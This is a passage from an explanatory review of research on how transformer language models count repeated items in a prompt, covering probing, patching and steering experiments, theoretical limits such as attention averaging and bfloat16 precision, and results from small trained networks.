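# How language models count repeated items in their context

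## Counting tasks and the tools used to study them

Counting the items in a list is a simple task, but large language models regularly get it wrong. They usually give the right number for short lists but not for lists beyond some length. The task needs no outside knowledge and the whole list is in the prompt, so it is a convenient way to study how a model combines information from many places in a text into one answer. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups examined the models' internal computations between the list and the number.

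Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, gave five small models a list containing the word "apple" ten times, asked how often the word appears, and allowed only an integer in reply. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 and the larger Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Of three Qwen2.5 models, the smallest answered 8 and the other two answered correctly. Venkatesh had each model always pick its most probable continuation, so the errors were not due to random sampling, and the answers were identical across ten runs. Larger models also fail, but at higher counts. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested 205 models, and none whose limit they could determine counted reliably past 627 items.

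A single-pass answer is a number that a model gives with no reasoning text before it. Many models can also produce a written tally, listing the items or partial counts before they answer. This is a different process because the model can reuse the partial results it has written.

### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. At each token's position, the model holds a vector, which is a long list of numbers. In Qwen3-8B, which several counting studies use, the vector has 4,096 numbers. It starts as an embedding, which represents the token alone, and then the model's 36 layers add to it in turn. Researchers call this growing sum the residual stream.

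A layer makes two additions. The attention heads go first. A head assigns a weight to each position it can draw on, the weights adding up to one, and copies a weighted average of information from those positions to the current one. Then comes the MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron"), which transforms each position's vector on its own, without looking at any other position. If h is the residual stream before the layer, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the two steps as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

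h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Since every step is an addition, the vector at any depth equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier attention heads and MLP blocks. Researchers can therefore separate the sum to see what each component contributed. Only attention moves information between positions, so at least one head must have carried any information about the fourth apple that affects the final answer.

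A layer processes all positions in parallel, so it cannot step through a list and add one for each item. Attention lets the vector at each position draw only on that position and earlier ones, so the fourth apple's vector can contain information about four apples but not about a fifth. Information at an item's position about how many items have appeared so far is called a running count, and one of the main aims of the research was to learn whether models keep one. Because attention only runs backward, the order of the prompt can also matter. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), who tested both orders, point out in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* that when the list comes before the question, the items' vectors take shape before anything in the text has mentioned counting.

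The answer position is the last position before the number. There, the output layer uses the final vector to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary (about 152,000 tokens in Qwen3-8B), and the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. A count stored at the items' positions can affect the answer only after attention heads move it to the answer position, where it must raise the logit of the correct digit or number word. Together, these steps are called the readout. A number may also take more than one token. The Qwen2.5 models write 10 as "1" followed by "0", so answering correctly takes two predictions.

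### Five tasks under one name

Papers use the word "counting" for at least five tasks, and a finding about one need not hold for another.

| Task | Example | What makes one unit | Does the count equal the list's length? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform list | "apple, apple, apple" | one repetition | Yes |
| One kind of item in a mixed list | the apples in "apple, peach, orange, pear, apple" | an item of the named kind | No |
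| Length of a list of different words | the items in "the, quick, brown, fox" | any item at all | Yes |
| Records scattered through a long text | audit reports buried in essays | a sentence of a given form | There is no list |
| Letters in a word | the letter i in "distribution" | a letter inside a token | No |

Uniform lists are the simplest case. Dai and Fan used a row of a's, each followed by a comma and a space. The correct answer was the number of letters, which is roughly half the number of tokens because the commas are tokens too. They wanted identical items because each one adds to the total without showing what it is, and because a partial count made midway ("forty so far") cannot be matched to the place where it was made. However, the count rises with the length of the list, so a model could do well by roughly estimating the text's length, and its answers alone would not reveal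 this.

Venkatesh replaced the fifth word in the ten-word list of apples with "banana", so that the correct count of apples was 9 while the list length was still 10. All five models failed, including the two that had counted ten apples correctly. Qwen2.5-3B still output 10, and Qwen2.5-7B output 8. In a mixed list, whether an item should be counted depends on the question. Hasani and colleagues used lists of fruit and asked for the number of either apples or all fruits. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) uses short passages in which the model must count cats while dogs and similar animals also appear. Its 4,320 prompts vary the number of cats (from one to twelve), the distractors, the length and the spacing.

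With a list of different words the model has no need to tell one kind from another, only to find where each item ends. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, built 1,300 such lists of three to fifteen items and gave the same ones to seven models. One might suspect that a model counts tokens, or chunks between spaces, and takes these for items. Their controls speak against it. Where items consisted of several words and their number was even, Qwen2.5-32B gave the number of items in some 65 to 78 percent of cases and the number of chunks in at most 12.5 percent. Lists of random letters and digits, which need about four times as many tokens per item, turned out easier than lists of common words for all seven models. (Random strings are also easier to tell apart, as Ait Hou and colleagues admit, so the comparison does not clear tokenization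 of every charge.)

When records are scattered through a long text, a model has to find them as well as count them. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) inserted up to twenty sentences of the form "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86" at random places in essays by the programmer Paul Graham, and asked models how many there were. The passages ran from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, and up to 100,000 for two models. Each record is a whole sentence of many tokens, and nearly everything else in the text is irrelevant. Shan and colleagues trimmed each passage to an exact length regardless of the number of records, so a model can't infer the count from the length, as it might with a list. However, a wrong total can mean either that the model missed a record or that it miscounted the ones it found.

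Counting the letters in a word is the best known counting task, but it differs from counting items in a list, such as apples, where each item has a position that could hold a running count. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, had models complete sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". If the model receives "distribution" as a single token, the three i's have no positions of their own, so no head can attend to them one at a time. The model can then use only what it learned in training about how the token is spelled.

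### Reading a count from the vectors

Researchers use some tools to read a model's internal vectors and others to change them. The most common reading tool is the probe, a simple model trained to predict a quantity from those vectors. Venkatesh ran Llama-3.2-1B on thirteen prompts with three to fifteen repetitions of a word and saved the vector at the last position after every layer. He then fitted a linear formula to predict the number of repetitions from the vector, each time testing it on a prompt left out of the fit. The usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. R² exceeded 0.99 from the first layer onward, even though the same model answers 8 when shown ten apples.

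For two reasons, the probe alone does not show that the model has the correct count but fails to output it.

A probe can succeed by reading something that only correlates with the count. In a list containing only apples, each additional apple moves the last position one place along, so a probe that reads position would score just as well as one that reads the count. Dai and Fan found that in mixed lists, the count of the target item and the total length can be read separately, along nearly perpendicular directions in the vector, so the probe is not simply measuring length there. Another concern is that a probe with thousands of inputs can be made to fit anything. Ait Hou and colleagues therefore also trained probes on shuffled counts, and these were right about 7 percent of the time, roughly what guessing among thirteen lengths would give.

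The other, more fundamental reason is that information can be present in a vector without affecting what the model does next. Researchers raised this concern well before anyone probed for counts. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) examined whether models rely on the properties that probes recover from their sentence representations, such as the tense of the main verb, to do their task. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, lists what people had taken a good probe score to prove, even how the model achieves its behavior, and notes the concern that a complex probe may learn features the network itself never uses. Counting studies mostly use linear probes, which reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. It is now a standard point that a probe measures, in the terms of *What do your logits know?* (2026), the availability of information and not its causal use.

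The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's output layer to an intermediate vector, skipping the remaining layers, to see which token that vector would favor. For ten apples in Llama-3.2-1B, the favored number is 12 after layer 13 and 8 after layer 14. The lens can miss a count that a probe detects, because a probe can use any direction in the vector, while the lens can use only the directions that the output layer uses. Hasani and colleagues found the lens too noisy for numbers and instead built CountScope, which inserts a vector into a new counting prompt and records the number the model outputs.

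### Changing the vectors

To show that a model uses a piece of information, one has to alter that information and see whether the answer changes. The crudest way is ablation, which removes a component's contribution and lets the rest of the model run. Venkatesh set the output of the MLP block in layer 14 of Llama-3.2-1B to zero. For twelve apples, the answer changed from 8 to 16; for ten, it stayed at 8. So the block affects the answer, but removing it does not correct the count, and the experiment shows little about what the block computes. An ablation also needs a comparison, since removing almost anything may do some damage. When Shan and colleagues switched off the heads that attend most to the records, they also switched off randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

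Activation patching replaces a vector with one from another run. Datta and colleagues paired a clean prompt, asking for the a's in "apple" (one), with a corrupted prompt asking for the a's in "ada" (two). They ran the clean prompt and stored its vectors, then ran the corrupted one and overwrote a single vector, at a chosen layer and position, with its clean counterpart. If the output turns back toward "one", that vector carried something that matters. To measure how far it turns, they took the logit of the clean prompt's correct answer minus the average logit of the two leading wrong answers, called this difference Δ, and computed

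restored share = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted)

A value of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean preference, 0 means it had no effect, and a negative value means it pushed the model further from the clean answer.

Hasani and colleagues also exchanged vectors between prompts with lists of different lengths. They measured the effect with a causal influence score, which averages the rise in the probability of the answer their hypothesis predicts and the fall in the probability of the original answer. The score is 1 when the predicted answer completely replaces the original. In Qwen2.5-7B, exchanging the list's vectors scored 0.61, because the answer tended to follow the list that the vectors came from. Exchanging the question's vectors scored 0.02.

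Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream instead of replacing the vector already there. Hasani and colleagues averaged the vectors of third items and of sixth items over many lists, then subtracted the first average from the second. Adding the difference to an apple in third place should make the model treat it as the sixth, and the model's answer did shift toward the number this predicts. In Shan and colleagues' task with scattered records, a probe at the end of each record could predict how many had appeared so far, with an R² of 0.91 in Qwen3-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. But pushing the last record's vector along the probe's direction did not reliably raise or lower the answer at any layer. This test used only ten prompts per model, and its models and task differed from those of Hasani and colleagues. The two studies also steered along different kinds of direction, and the direction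 that best predicts a count need not be the one along which a model's vectors move as the count grows.

The result also depends on where one intervenes. Dai and Fan found that a probe could read the count at the last position of the prompt in all six open-weight models they studied, but editing the count there left the answer unchanged in almost every case. When they instead shifted the count at every item position, from the middle layers onward, the answer moved in three of the six models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each unit of shift. In those three, the count at the items therefore affects the answer. The lack of effect in the other three is harder to interpret, because they may store the count in a form that the edit missed or carry it by more than one route. Barez and colleagues warn that positive results can also be incomplete, since an experiment can identify one real causal path and miss others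 that contribute to the same behavior.

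## Ways a transformer can compute a count in one pass

Counting is hard for attention because a head averages vectors instead of adding them up. If every apple in a list has the same vector v, a head that spreads its weight evenly returns v for 5 apples and for 50, so later layers can't use that output to tell the two lists apart. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version in *Transformers need glasses!*. In a transformer with no information about position and no causal mask (the rule against attending to later positions), a given token's vector depends only on the proportions of the different tokens in the input. A 1 in "10" therefore has the same vector as a 1 in "1100" at every layer. Such a model could work out that half of the digits are ones, but not how many ones there are.

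Restoring the mask does not let a transformer count a list of identical tokens. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2025) trained small transformers to output, at each token in such a list, how many had appeared so far. Without a position code, accuracy was 2 percent even at training lengths. It was no better with rotary codes, the kind most common in large models. Rotary codes rotate the vectors a head uses to compute its weights, but not the vectors it averages, so the average is still v however long the list is. Putting a single distinct token in front of the list raised accuracy at training lengths to 100 percent in both cases.

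### The start token's share

Many models put a special start token before every input. If an attention head gives equal weight to the start token and each of n matching items, and no weight to anything else, each weight is 1/(n+1) because the weights add up to one. If the start token's vector has a 1 in some coordinate where the items' vectors have a 0, the head's output has 1/(n+1) in that coordinate. An MLP block can then invert this value to recover n.

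*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. RASP computes the length of an input by marking the first position with 1 and all others with 0, averaging these values, and taking the reciprocal. The same layer can also supply a running count. Every position computes its own average in parallel, over the first position and the apples so far, so the third apple gets 1/4 and the tenth gets 1/11.

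The trouble is that the shares crowd together. For 9 and 10 items they are 0.1000 and 0.0909, which are easy to tell apart. For 99 and 100 items they are 0.01000 and 0.00990. In general the gap between n and n+1 items is

1/(n+1) − 1/(n+2) = 1/((n+1)(n+2))

so a list eleven times as long leaves a gap roughly a hundred times smaller.

To invert such numbers, an MLP block with the usual ReLU units must approximate the curve 1/x with straight segments where the curve is steepest. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) states that the block's width must grow in proportion to n. That requirement seems too strict if rounding to the nearest whole number is good enough. A straight line between the points for counts a and b misses the curve by at most (√b − √a)², so ten segments, lowered slightly, bring every count up to 100 within half a unit. The width then grows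 in proportion to √n instead of n.

A language model picks a token instead of computing a number, so it may not have to invert the start token's share of attention to get the count. *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2024) shows that one hidden unit is enough if the output layer scores each possible count with its own linear function of that unit's value. For example, if z is the start token's share and z_k is its value for k items, the output layer can score each count k as 2·z·z_k − z_k². The highest score always goes to the k whose z_k is nearest to z. With nine items, the score for 9 is 0.0100 and the score for 10 is 0.0099. This margin is so small that a model would need large weights to choose 9 confidently.

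In a mixed list, the other items also receive a little attention, because softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. If matching items and the start token get an attention score of T and the rest get 0, the r remaining items together weigh as much as r/e^T extra matching items. To keep that below half an item, T must exceed 5.3 for 100 other items and 9.9 for 10,000. Yehudai and colleagues note that this growth of T with the logarithm of the length is a practical difficulty for training.

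### Where neighboring counts merge

Many models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. Between 1/256 and 1/128, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are 1/32,768 apart. From 180 items onward, neighboring shares are closer together than that, so different counts can round to the same number. This first happens at 189 and 190 items, whose shares, 1/190 = 0.005263 and 1/191 = 0.005236, both round to 0.005249. For the 256 different counts from 256 to 511, bfloat16 has only 128 values.

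Most of this error comes from bfloat16's limited precision, not from the inversion. A model that stored n itself in one bfloat16 number would be exact up to 256 but would round 257 to 256. With or without the inversion, neighboring large counts differ by about one part in n, and as n grows, that difference becomes too small for eight binary digits to represent. A model can avoid this limit by spreading the count over several coordinates. A model that works in bfloat16 and counts to 627, the highest limit Dai and Fan report, must do this or something similar.

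Barbero and colleagues show that the crowding extends beyond this construction. They compare a sequence with a copy in which the last token is repeated once more. As the sequence gets longer, the final vectors of the two become arbitrarily close. They prove this layer by layer. In a long sequence, each token gets only a tiny share of the attention, so one more token hardly changes the average. The MLP block turns these nearly equal inputs into nearly equal outputs, and the same argument then applies to the next layer. At finite precision, the two vectors eventually become identical, so the model must give the same count for both sequences, and at least one of those counts is wrong.

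The theorem requires all vectors to be bounded and the influence of position to fade to zero with distance. The extra token must also repeat the last one, since otherwise the residual stream would carry the difference forward by itself. The theorem doesn't give the length at which the vectors merge, so Barbero and colleagues measured it in the open model Gemma 7B, using rows of ones. At about 50 digits, the final vectors for a row and for the same row with one more digit were nearly as close as machine precision allows. With random digits it took a longer row, and in a copying task, commas after every third digit kept the vectors well apart. The figure of 50 therefore applies to one model on an especially hard kind of input. Models that count hundreds of items exactly must either break the condition on position or keep the vectors apart by other means.

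### What small networks learn

A construction shows only that suitable weights exist. Behrens and colleagues tested whether training finds them, using one-layer networks on lists of ten tokens drawn from 32 kinds. At each token, the network had to output how often that token occurs in the whole list, so for A, B, D, D, B, B the answers are 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. They varied the vector dimension and the width of the MLP block from 1 to 128 and trained five networks for each combination.

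One of the two methods that emerged is relation-based counting, in which attention compares each token with all the others and puts the result in a single direction, which the MLP block then uses. This takes so little width that one network with a start token and only two hidden units reached 99.9 percent accuracy. Behrens and colleagues then gave that network's MLP block artificial mixtures containing different proportions of the start token's vector. The predicted count changed at the expected proportions for different kinds of item, which is good evidence that the network uses the start token's proportion to determine the count.

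In inventory-based counting, the MLP block stores the vocabulary in its weights instead. Each hidden unit responds to one kind of token. Only the unit for the token at the current position activates, and the strength of its activation depends on how common that token is in the blend. The block therefore needs at least one hidden unit per kind of token, which is 32 here. Networks with softmax attention but no start token had to count this way. Their attention weights add up to one whatever the list contains, so a direction shared by all tokens carries no information about the count.

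Every list had ten tokens, which makes the task easier because a proportion determines a count when the length is fixed. The networks also had no position codes and no causal mask. The results show how attention and the MLP block can divide the work, but not whether either method works for lists of other lengths.

Golkar, Bietti and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Counting*, did test that. Their inputs were 512 tokens long, made up of zeros and ones with four regions marked off by square brackets, and the network had to give the number of ones in each region. The best network did it in two steps. In the first layer, each 1 attended to the brackets before it, which marked it with the region it was in. In the second, the network had one position for each region's answer, and from there its single head attended only to the ones in that region and to the start token. The scores for the possible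 answers were then

n · a₁ · v₁ + a_start · v_start

where a₁ and a_start are the attention weights of a single 1 and of the start token, and v₁ and v_start are their contributions to the scores. One contribution rises across the possible answers and the other falls, so that their sum peaks at n. The peak gets wider as n grows, so the network becomes less sure between neighboring numbers at higher counts.

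Networks trained without a start token used other tokens in its place. All of them did well on the original test but failed when the inputs changed. One used the closing brackets, of which there had always been four. It still worked on inputs of 300 tokens but failed when there were three regions. Others used the zeros, which make up about half of any input. These networks handled three regions but failed on the shorter, 300-token inputs. Apparently, a head can use anything that stays constant during training as a fixed weight to measure the items against, but the count goes wrong once that thing changes. A large model's prompt contains many things that could be used this way.

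### Reading the count from position

A transformer can also compute the count in a uniform list from token positions. If each apple is one token and a comma follows it, the apple at position p is number (p − s)/2 + 1, where s is the position of the first apple. An attention head has to find the first apple and pass on its position, and the MLP block does the subtraction.

Chang and Bisk found networks that work this way. The networks had to output the running count modulo 10, so that 0 comes after 9. The position numbers started at a random value so that no network could learn a fixed table from position to answer. The successful networks had a head that attended to the first token, and their internal vectors formed clusters by position modulo 10. Only networks that add a position code to the token's vector succeeded on this task, because only they can distinguish the first of many identical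 tokens from the rest.

Counting by position fails when anything other than the counted items takes up positions. When Venkatesh replaced one of ten apples with a banana, Qwen2.5-3B still answered 10, which is what this method would give. The method also fails if items vary in their number of tokens, or if the list extends past the positions the model was trained on.

A transformer can count the matching tokens in a mixed list by combining two attention heads. One head spreads its attention evenly over the N tokens so far, giving the first token a share of 1/N. The other measures the proportion of tokens that match, k/N, where k is the number of matches. Dividing the second value by the first gives k. Chang and Bisk propose this as the method behind their best results on lists of ten kinds of token, where the model has to number each token among its own kind.

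### Adding one item after another

If a transformer counts by adding one at a time, as people mostly do, each addition uses up a layer, because a position can build on another position's result only in a later layer. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (Ouellette, Pfister and Jud, 2023) concludes that a network with N layers can count to about N in this way, or to some fixed multiple of N. Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, would then run out of layers after a few dozen items. But that limit applies only to strictly one-by-one addition. If each layer merged neighboring partial counts in pairs, the highest reachable count would double with every layer. Averaging takes in the whole list in a single layer.

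A recurrent network has no such problem. It reads one token at a time and updates a stored state, so, as Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, point out, it can increase a counter at every step however long the input is. (A transformer gains something similar when it writes partial counts into its own text.)

Chang and Bisk compared the two designs on inputs longer than those in training. In the "counting on" task, the network counts up from a number given at the start of the input. Training covers every number word up to 100, but never more than 50 items per input. In the task with ten kinds, no kind occurs more than ten times, and only the length of the list is new in the test. The table gives the percentage of correct outputs beyond the training length, for the best of five runs with four layers.

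| Network | Counting on | Modulo 10 | Ten kinds, each counted separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no position code | 46 | 12 | 100 |
| Transformer, sinusoidal code | 49 | 100 | 100 |
| Transformer, learned position vectors | 52 | 100 | 100 |
| Transformer, rotary code | 99 | 12 | 53 |
| Transformer, position in one coordinate | 84 | 12 | 98 |
| Simple recurrent network | 100 | 100 | 85 |
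| LSTM (recurrent network with gates) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| S4 (newer recurrent design) | 100 | 100 | 73 |
| Mamba (newer recurrent design) | 98 | 17 | 97 |
| RWKV (newer recurrent design) | 94 | 13 | 100 |

No position code works for all three tasks. Rotary codes do poorly with ten kinds of token, where a head should attend by token identity only. Chang and Bisk suspect this is because rotary codes make attention depend on distance. Rotary codes are the only ones that nearly solve the counting-on task, but that success disappeared when the test lists were four times as long as the training lists. A single-layer LSTM can do all three tasks. Newer recurrent designs, which simplify the state update so that training can run in parallel, lose part of that ability.

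Adding the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on to the training data didn't help Chang and Bisk's transformers count past the longest list they had been trained on, either. The transformers recited the sequence perfectly but got every longer list wrong. These results come from the best runs, and the median run was often much worse. With position encoded in one coordinate, for example, accuracy at counting on was 84 percent in the best run and 31 percent in the median run.

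### Vocabulary, vector size and length

Yehudai and colleagues study how the difficulty of counting in mixed lists depends on the vocabulary size m, the vector dimension d and the list length n. If d is at least m, each kind of token can have its own coordinate. A head that averages the whole list then produces a histogram of each kind's count divided by n, and the MLP block looks up the relevant entry. This solves the task perfectly for any given length. If m exceeds d, the tokens have to share directions and their counts interfere. Once m is at least 2d, some inputs produce an error of the order of √n.

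That argument concerns one construction. A broader theorem covers any transformer with L layers and H heads per layer, provided that its token vectors are no longer than R and that its value matrices and MLP blocks stretch differences by no more than K₁ and K₂. For some input of N + 1 tokens, its error is at least

N/2 − (H·K₁·K₂)^L · R / (m^(1/d) − 1)

The proof uses an input of N copies of one token followed by the token to be counted. If the last token matches the others, the answer is about N; otherwise it is about 0. When m token vectors share a space with far fewer dimensions, d, two of them must lie close together. Swapping one for the other as the last token barely changes the input, so a network that can amplify differences only by a limited amount cannot change its answer by N. As m grows with d fixed, the subtracted term in the lower bound on the error shrinks, and the bound approaches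 half the length of the list.

The related task of finding how often the most common token occurs is harder, because the network must in effect count every kind of token at once. Yehudai and colleagues prove that, for a single layer, the product of the vector dimension, the number of heads and the bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to the smaller of m and n. This bound holds for weights of any size but does not extend to deeper networks.

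Yehudai and colleagues also trained small transformers with vectors of 16, 32 and 64 dimensions on vocabularies of 16 to 512 tokens. The error grew with vocabulary size until it matched that of always guessing the average. With more dimensions, layers or heads, this happened at larger vocabularies. The researchers describe a sharp transition where the vocabulary size m exceeds the dimension d, but they also describe the decline as steady. Sequence length had a more abrupt effect, as networks trained on sequences of 50 tokens failed as soon as the test sequences were longer.

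### What carries over to large models

The general bound is very weak at the scale of a real model. Qwen3-8B has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 dimensions, so m^(1/d) − 1 is about 0.003. Even if H·K₁·K₂ were only 2 and R were 1, the subtracted term would be about 24 trillion for 36 layers, and the theorem would guarantee an error only for lists of more than 40 trillion items. Exact counting is also possible when the vocabulary is larger than the vector dimension. Behrens and colleagues construct a network with softmax attention and a start token that needs only two or three more dimensions than the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size. For 152,000 tokens that is 20 dimensions, though the attention must be very sharp to distinguish the tokens.

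*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers can check any condition built from polynomial inequalities in the token counts, such as whether the number of a's times the number of b's exceeds the number of c's. The proof establishes that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. A yes-or-no comparison can also be easier than stating a number. For example, whether a list has more apples than pears depends only on their proportions, which averaging preserves.

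The small trained networks are closer to real language models, but they have one to four layers and were trained only to count. Large models see far more varied data, which seems to matter. Yehudai and colleagues asked four pretrained transformers of 2 to 4 billion parameters for immediate answers. Errors grew with length in all four, but far more steeply in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B than in Qwen 2.5 3B and Phi 3.5 Mini, which had more code, mathematics or synthetic reasoning text in their training. The four models share the same basic design, so architecture alone can't explain a difference that large.

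The small networks suggest signs to look for in a large one. A model that relies on the start token's share of attention should confuse neighboring numbers more often as the list grows, and changing that share should change its answer. If a model counts by position, items of other kinds should inflate the count. If it adds strictly one by one, it should start to fail at a point set by its number of layers. A large model may use several of these methods at once, so its answers alone are unlikely to show which ones. The vectors at the individual items are more informative, because a method that runs at every position should leave a partial count at each item.

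## The running count stored at each item

Suppose a model is given a list of N items and a question about one kind of item. Let c_i be the number of items of that kind among the first i. For the list "apple, apple, pear, apple" and a question about apples, c₁ to c₄ are 1, 2, 2 and 3. The model keeps a running count if its vectors at the position of item i determine c_i.

A model may compute the running count c_i afresh at each item by attending to the whole list so far, as the averaging methods do, or it may take the count from an earlier item and add to it. Both methods leave the same number at item i, so reading the vectors cannot distinguish them. An experimenter can distinguish them by changing the count at one item and then reading the counts at later items. Later counts continue from the altered number if the model updates an earlier count, and keep their old values if it recomputes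 the count each time.

In uniform lists, c_i equals i, so they also cannot show whether that number is a count or a position in the list. The two differ in the list with the pear, where the last apple is the third apple but the fourth item.

### Reading a single item with CountScope

Hasani and colleagues use CountScope to read the number stored at a single item. They run the model on a list, for example nine apples, and save the vectors of one item, say the sixth apple, at every layer. They then run the model on a short blank prompt that contains a placeholder word and a question about how many there are. During this run, they overwrite the placeholder's vectors with the saved ones and record the probability of each number as the answer. Nothing in the blank prompt suggests a 6, so if the model outputs 6, the number came from the apple's vectors.

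The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B, with the question placed before the list. Each entry is the probability of the number n when CountScope reads the nth item, or the comma just before that item. The mixed lists in this table have no repeated items.

| n | nth item, uniform list | nth item, mixed list | Comma before it, uniform list | Comma before it, mixed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | – |
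| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 9 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

In uniform lists, CountScope reads an item's number almost perfectly up to the seventh item and still fairly reliably at the ninth. In mixed lists, it does so only for the first three. Hasani and colleagues describe the mixed pattern as slightly weaker, which understates the difference. From the fifth item of a mixed list on, the most probable number is always 5.

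Yet when Hasani and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B for the total number of items in these lists, it answered correctly every time. The commas may explain why. At the ninth item of a mixed list, the number 9 has a probability of only 0.12, compared with 0.90 at the comma before that item.

The counts at the commas also run ahead. The first comma reads 1, but each later comma gives the number of the item after it, so the second reads 3 and the third reads 4. Attention only runs backward, so a comma's vector can't contain anything about the item that follows. The number has to refer to the next position in the list. The last comma of a nine-item list therefore already carries the correct total.

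CountScope also works on text that is not a list. Hasani and colleagues repeated a word in short sentences with changing labels, as in "Keyword: apple. Repeat: apple. Confirm: apple." The correct number had an average probability of 0.81, compared with an average of 0.02 for each wrong number.

These results show that the model can turn an item's vectors into a number when a prompt asks for one. But because the blank prompt asks for a count, the model may report any number-like information in the vectors as a count, including the item's position in the list. Like a probe, CountScope also does not show that the model uses the number in an ordinary answer.

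### Removing and overwriting parts of the list

Hasani and colleagues tested which part of the prompt the answer depends on by putting the question after the list and setting the vectors of one or the other to zero. Zeroing the list's vectors lowered the probability of the correct number by 0.73 on average, while zeroing the question's lowered it by only 0.03. The drop from zeroing the list's vectors grew with the count, from almost nothing for lists of one or two items to 0.99 for nine. This agrees with the experiment in which they exchanged vectors between prompts and the answer followed the list, not the question.

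Blanking only the last item lowered the probability of the correct number by 0.95. Hasani and colleagues take this as a sign that the last item stores the total. But a model that added up the items at the end would also get the wrong number if one of them were blank, so the result does not distinguish between the two explanations.

The commas also matter. Hasani and colleagues replaced the vectors at every comma in a list with those from the first comma, which carry a count of 1, and left the items unchanged. In uniform lists, the probability of the correct number fell by 0.26 for three items, 0.54 for four and 0.83 for five, and it fell almost to zero for six or more. The drop was at least as large in mixed lists at almost every length.

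Tests with altered text suggest that Qwen2.5, at least, does not simply count commas. The table gives the percentage of uniform lists that Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, a model of similar size, counted correctly.

| Commas in the list | Qwen2.5, question first | Qwen2.5, question last | Llama 3, question first | Llama 3, question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 92 | 92 | 94 | 94 |
| None | 100 | 97 | 25 | 19 |
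| Some deleted | 14 | 56 | 11 | 8 |
| Some repeated | 17 | 8 | 44 | 56 |
| Some replaced by other marks | 8 | 8 | 11 | 17 |

Before rounding, all of these figures are multiples of 1/36, so each probably comes from a few dozen prompts, but the differences are large enough to hold despite the small samples. Qwen2.5 counts a row of apples without any commas at least as well as one with them. It counts badly when the row is irregular, with some commas missing, doubled or different. It seems to use whatever repeats steadily, as commas usually do. Llama 3 depends much more on the commas themselves.

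### Adding to a stored count

If the count at an item is a separate part of its vector, it should be possible to change the count without changing the rest. Some evidence suggests that it is separate. In layer 22 of Qwen2.5-7B, the vector for the third item in a list of one fruit resembles the vector for the third item in a list of another fruit more than it resembles those for items at other positions. The representations of neighboring counts are also closer together at higher counts, which fits with models confusing large counts more easily than small ones.

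This fits the steering experiment by Hasani and colleagues, who shifted the model's answer by taking the difference between the average vectors of two places and adding it to an item. They did this only in layers 21 to 26 of 28. The causal influence scores were 0.69, 0.66, 0.85 and 0.60 for shifts of one, two, three and four places.

They then took difference vectors from lists of fruit and added them to items in lists of animals. The model gave the predicted number in 54 percent of cases for a shift of one place, and in 58, 78 and 81 percent for shifts of two, three and four. So a good part of the count is stored the same way whatever the items are. Larger shifts worked better. The vectors of neighboring places are similar, so a small shift may be too weak to change the answer.

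The experiment does not show whether the vectors encode a count or a position in the list. Hasani and colleagues averaged by position, so what they added would be the same in either case.

### Continuing a count from another list

The most direct test of updating copies vectors from the end of one list to the beginning of another. For example, with a source list of seven apples and a target list of five, Hasani and colleagues copy the vectors of the sixth and seventh apples in the source list over those of the first and second apples in the target list. The model then processes the rest of the target list as usual.

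The text still contains five apples, and a model that recomputes the count at each item from the apples it can attend to should answer 5. But the third apple now follows one that carries a 7. If the model updates the count, the third apple should carry 8, the fourth 9 and the fifth 10, and the answer should be 10. In general, if k items move from a source list of length N_source to a target list of length N_target, updating predicts the answer

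N_source + N_target − k

which is 7 + 5 − 2 = 10 in the example. With CountScope, Hasani and colleagues confirmed that the item right after the moved ones carried N_source + 1.

For one, two and three moved items, Qwen2.5-7B's causal influence scores were 0.23, 0.90 and 0.71 when the question came before the list, and 0.10, 0.16 and 0.16 when it came after. The underlying probabilities are more informative than the scores.

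| Question | Items moved | Qwen2.5, predicted answer | Qwen2.5, original answer | Llama 3, predicted answer | Llama 3, original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| First | 2 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
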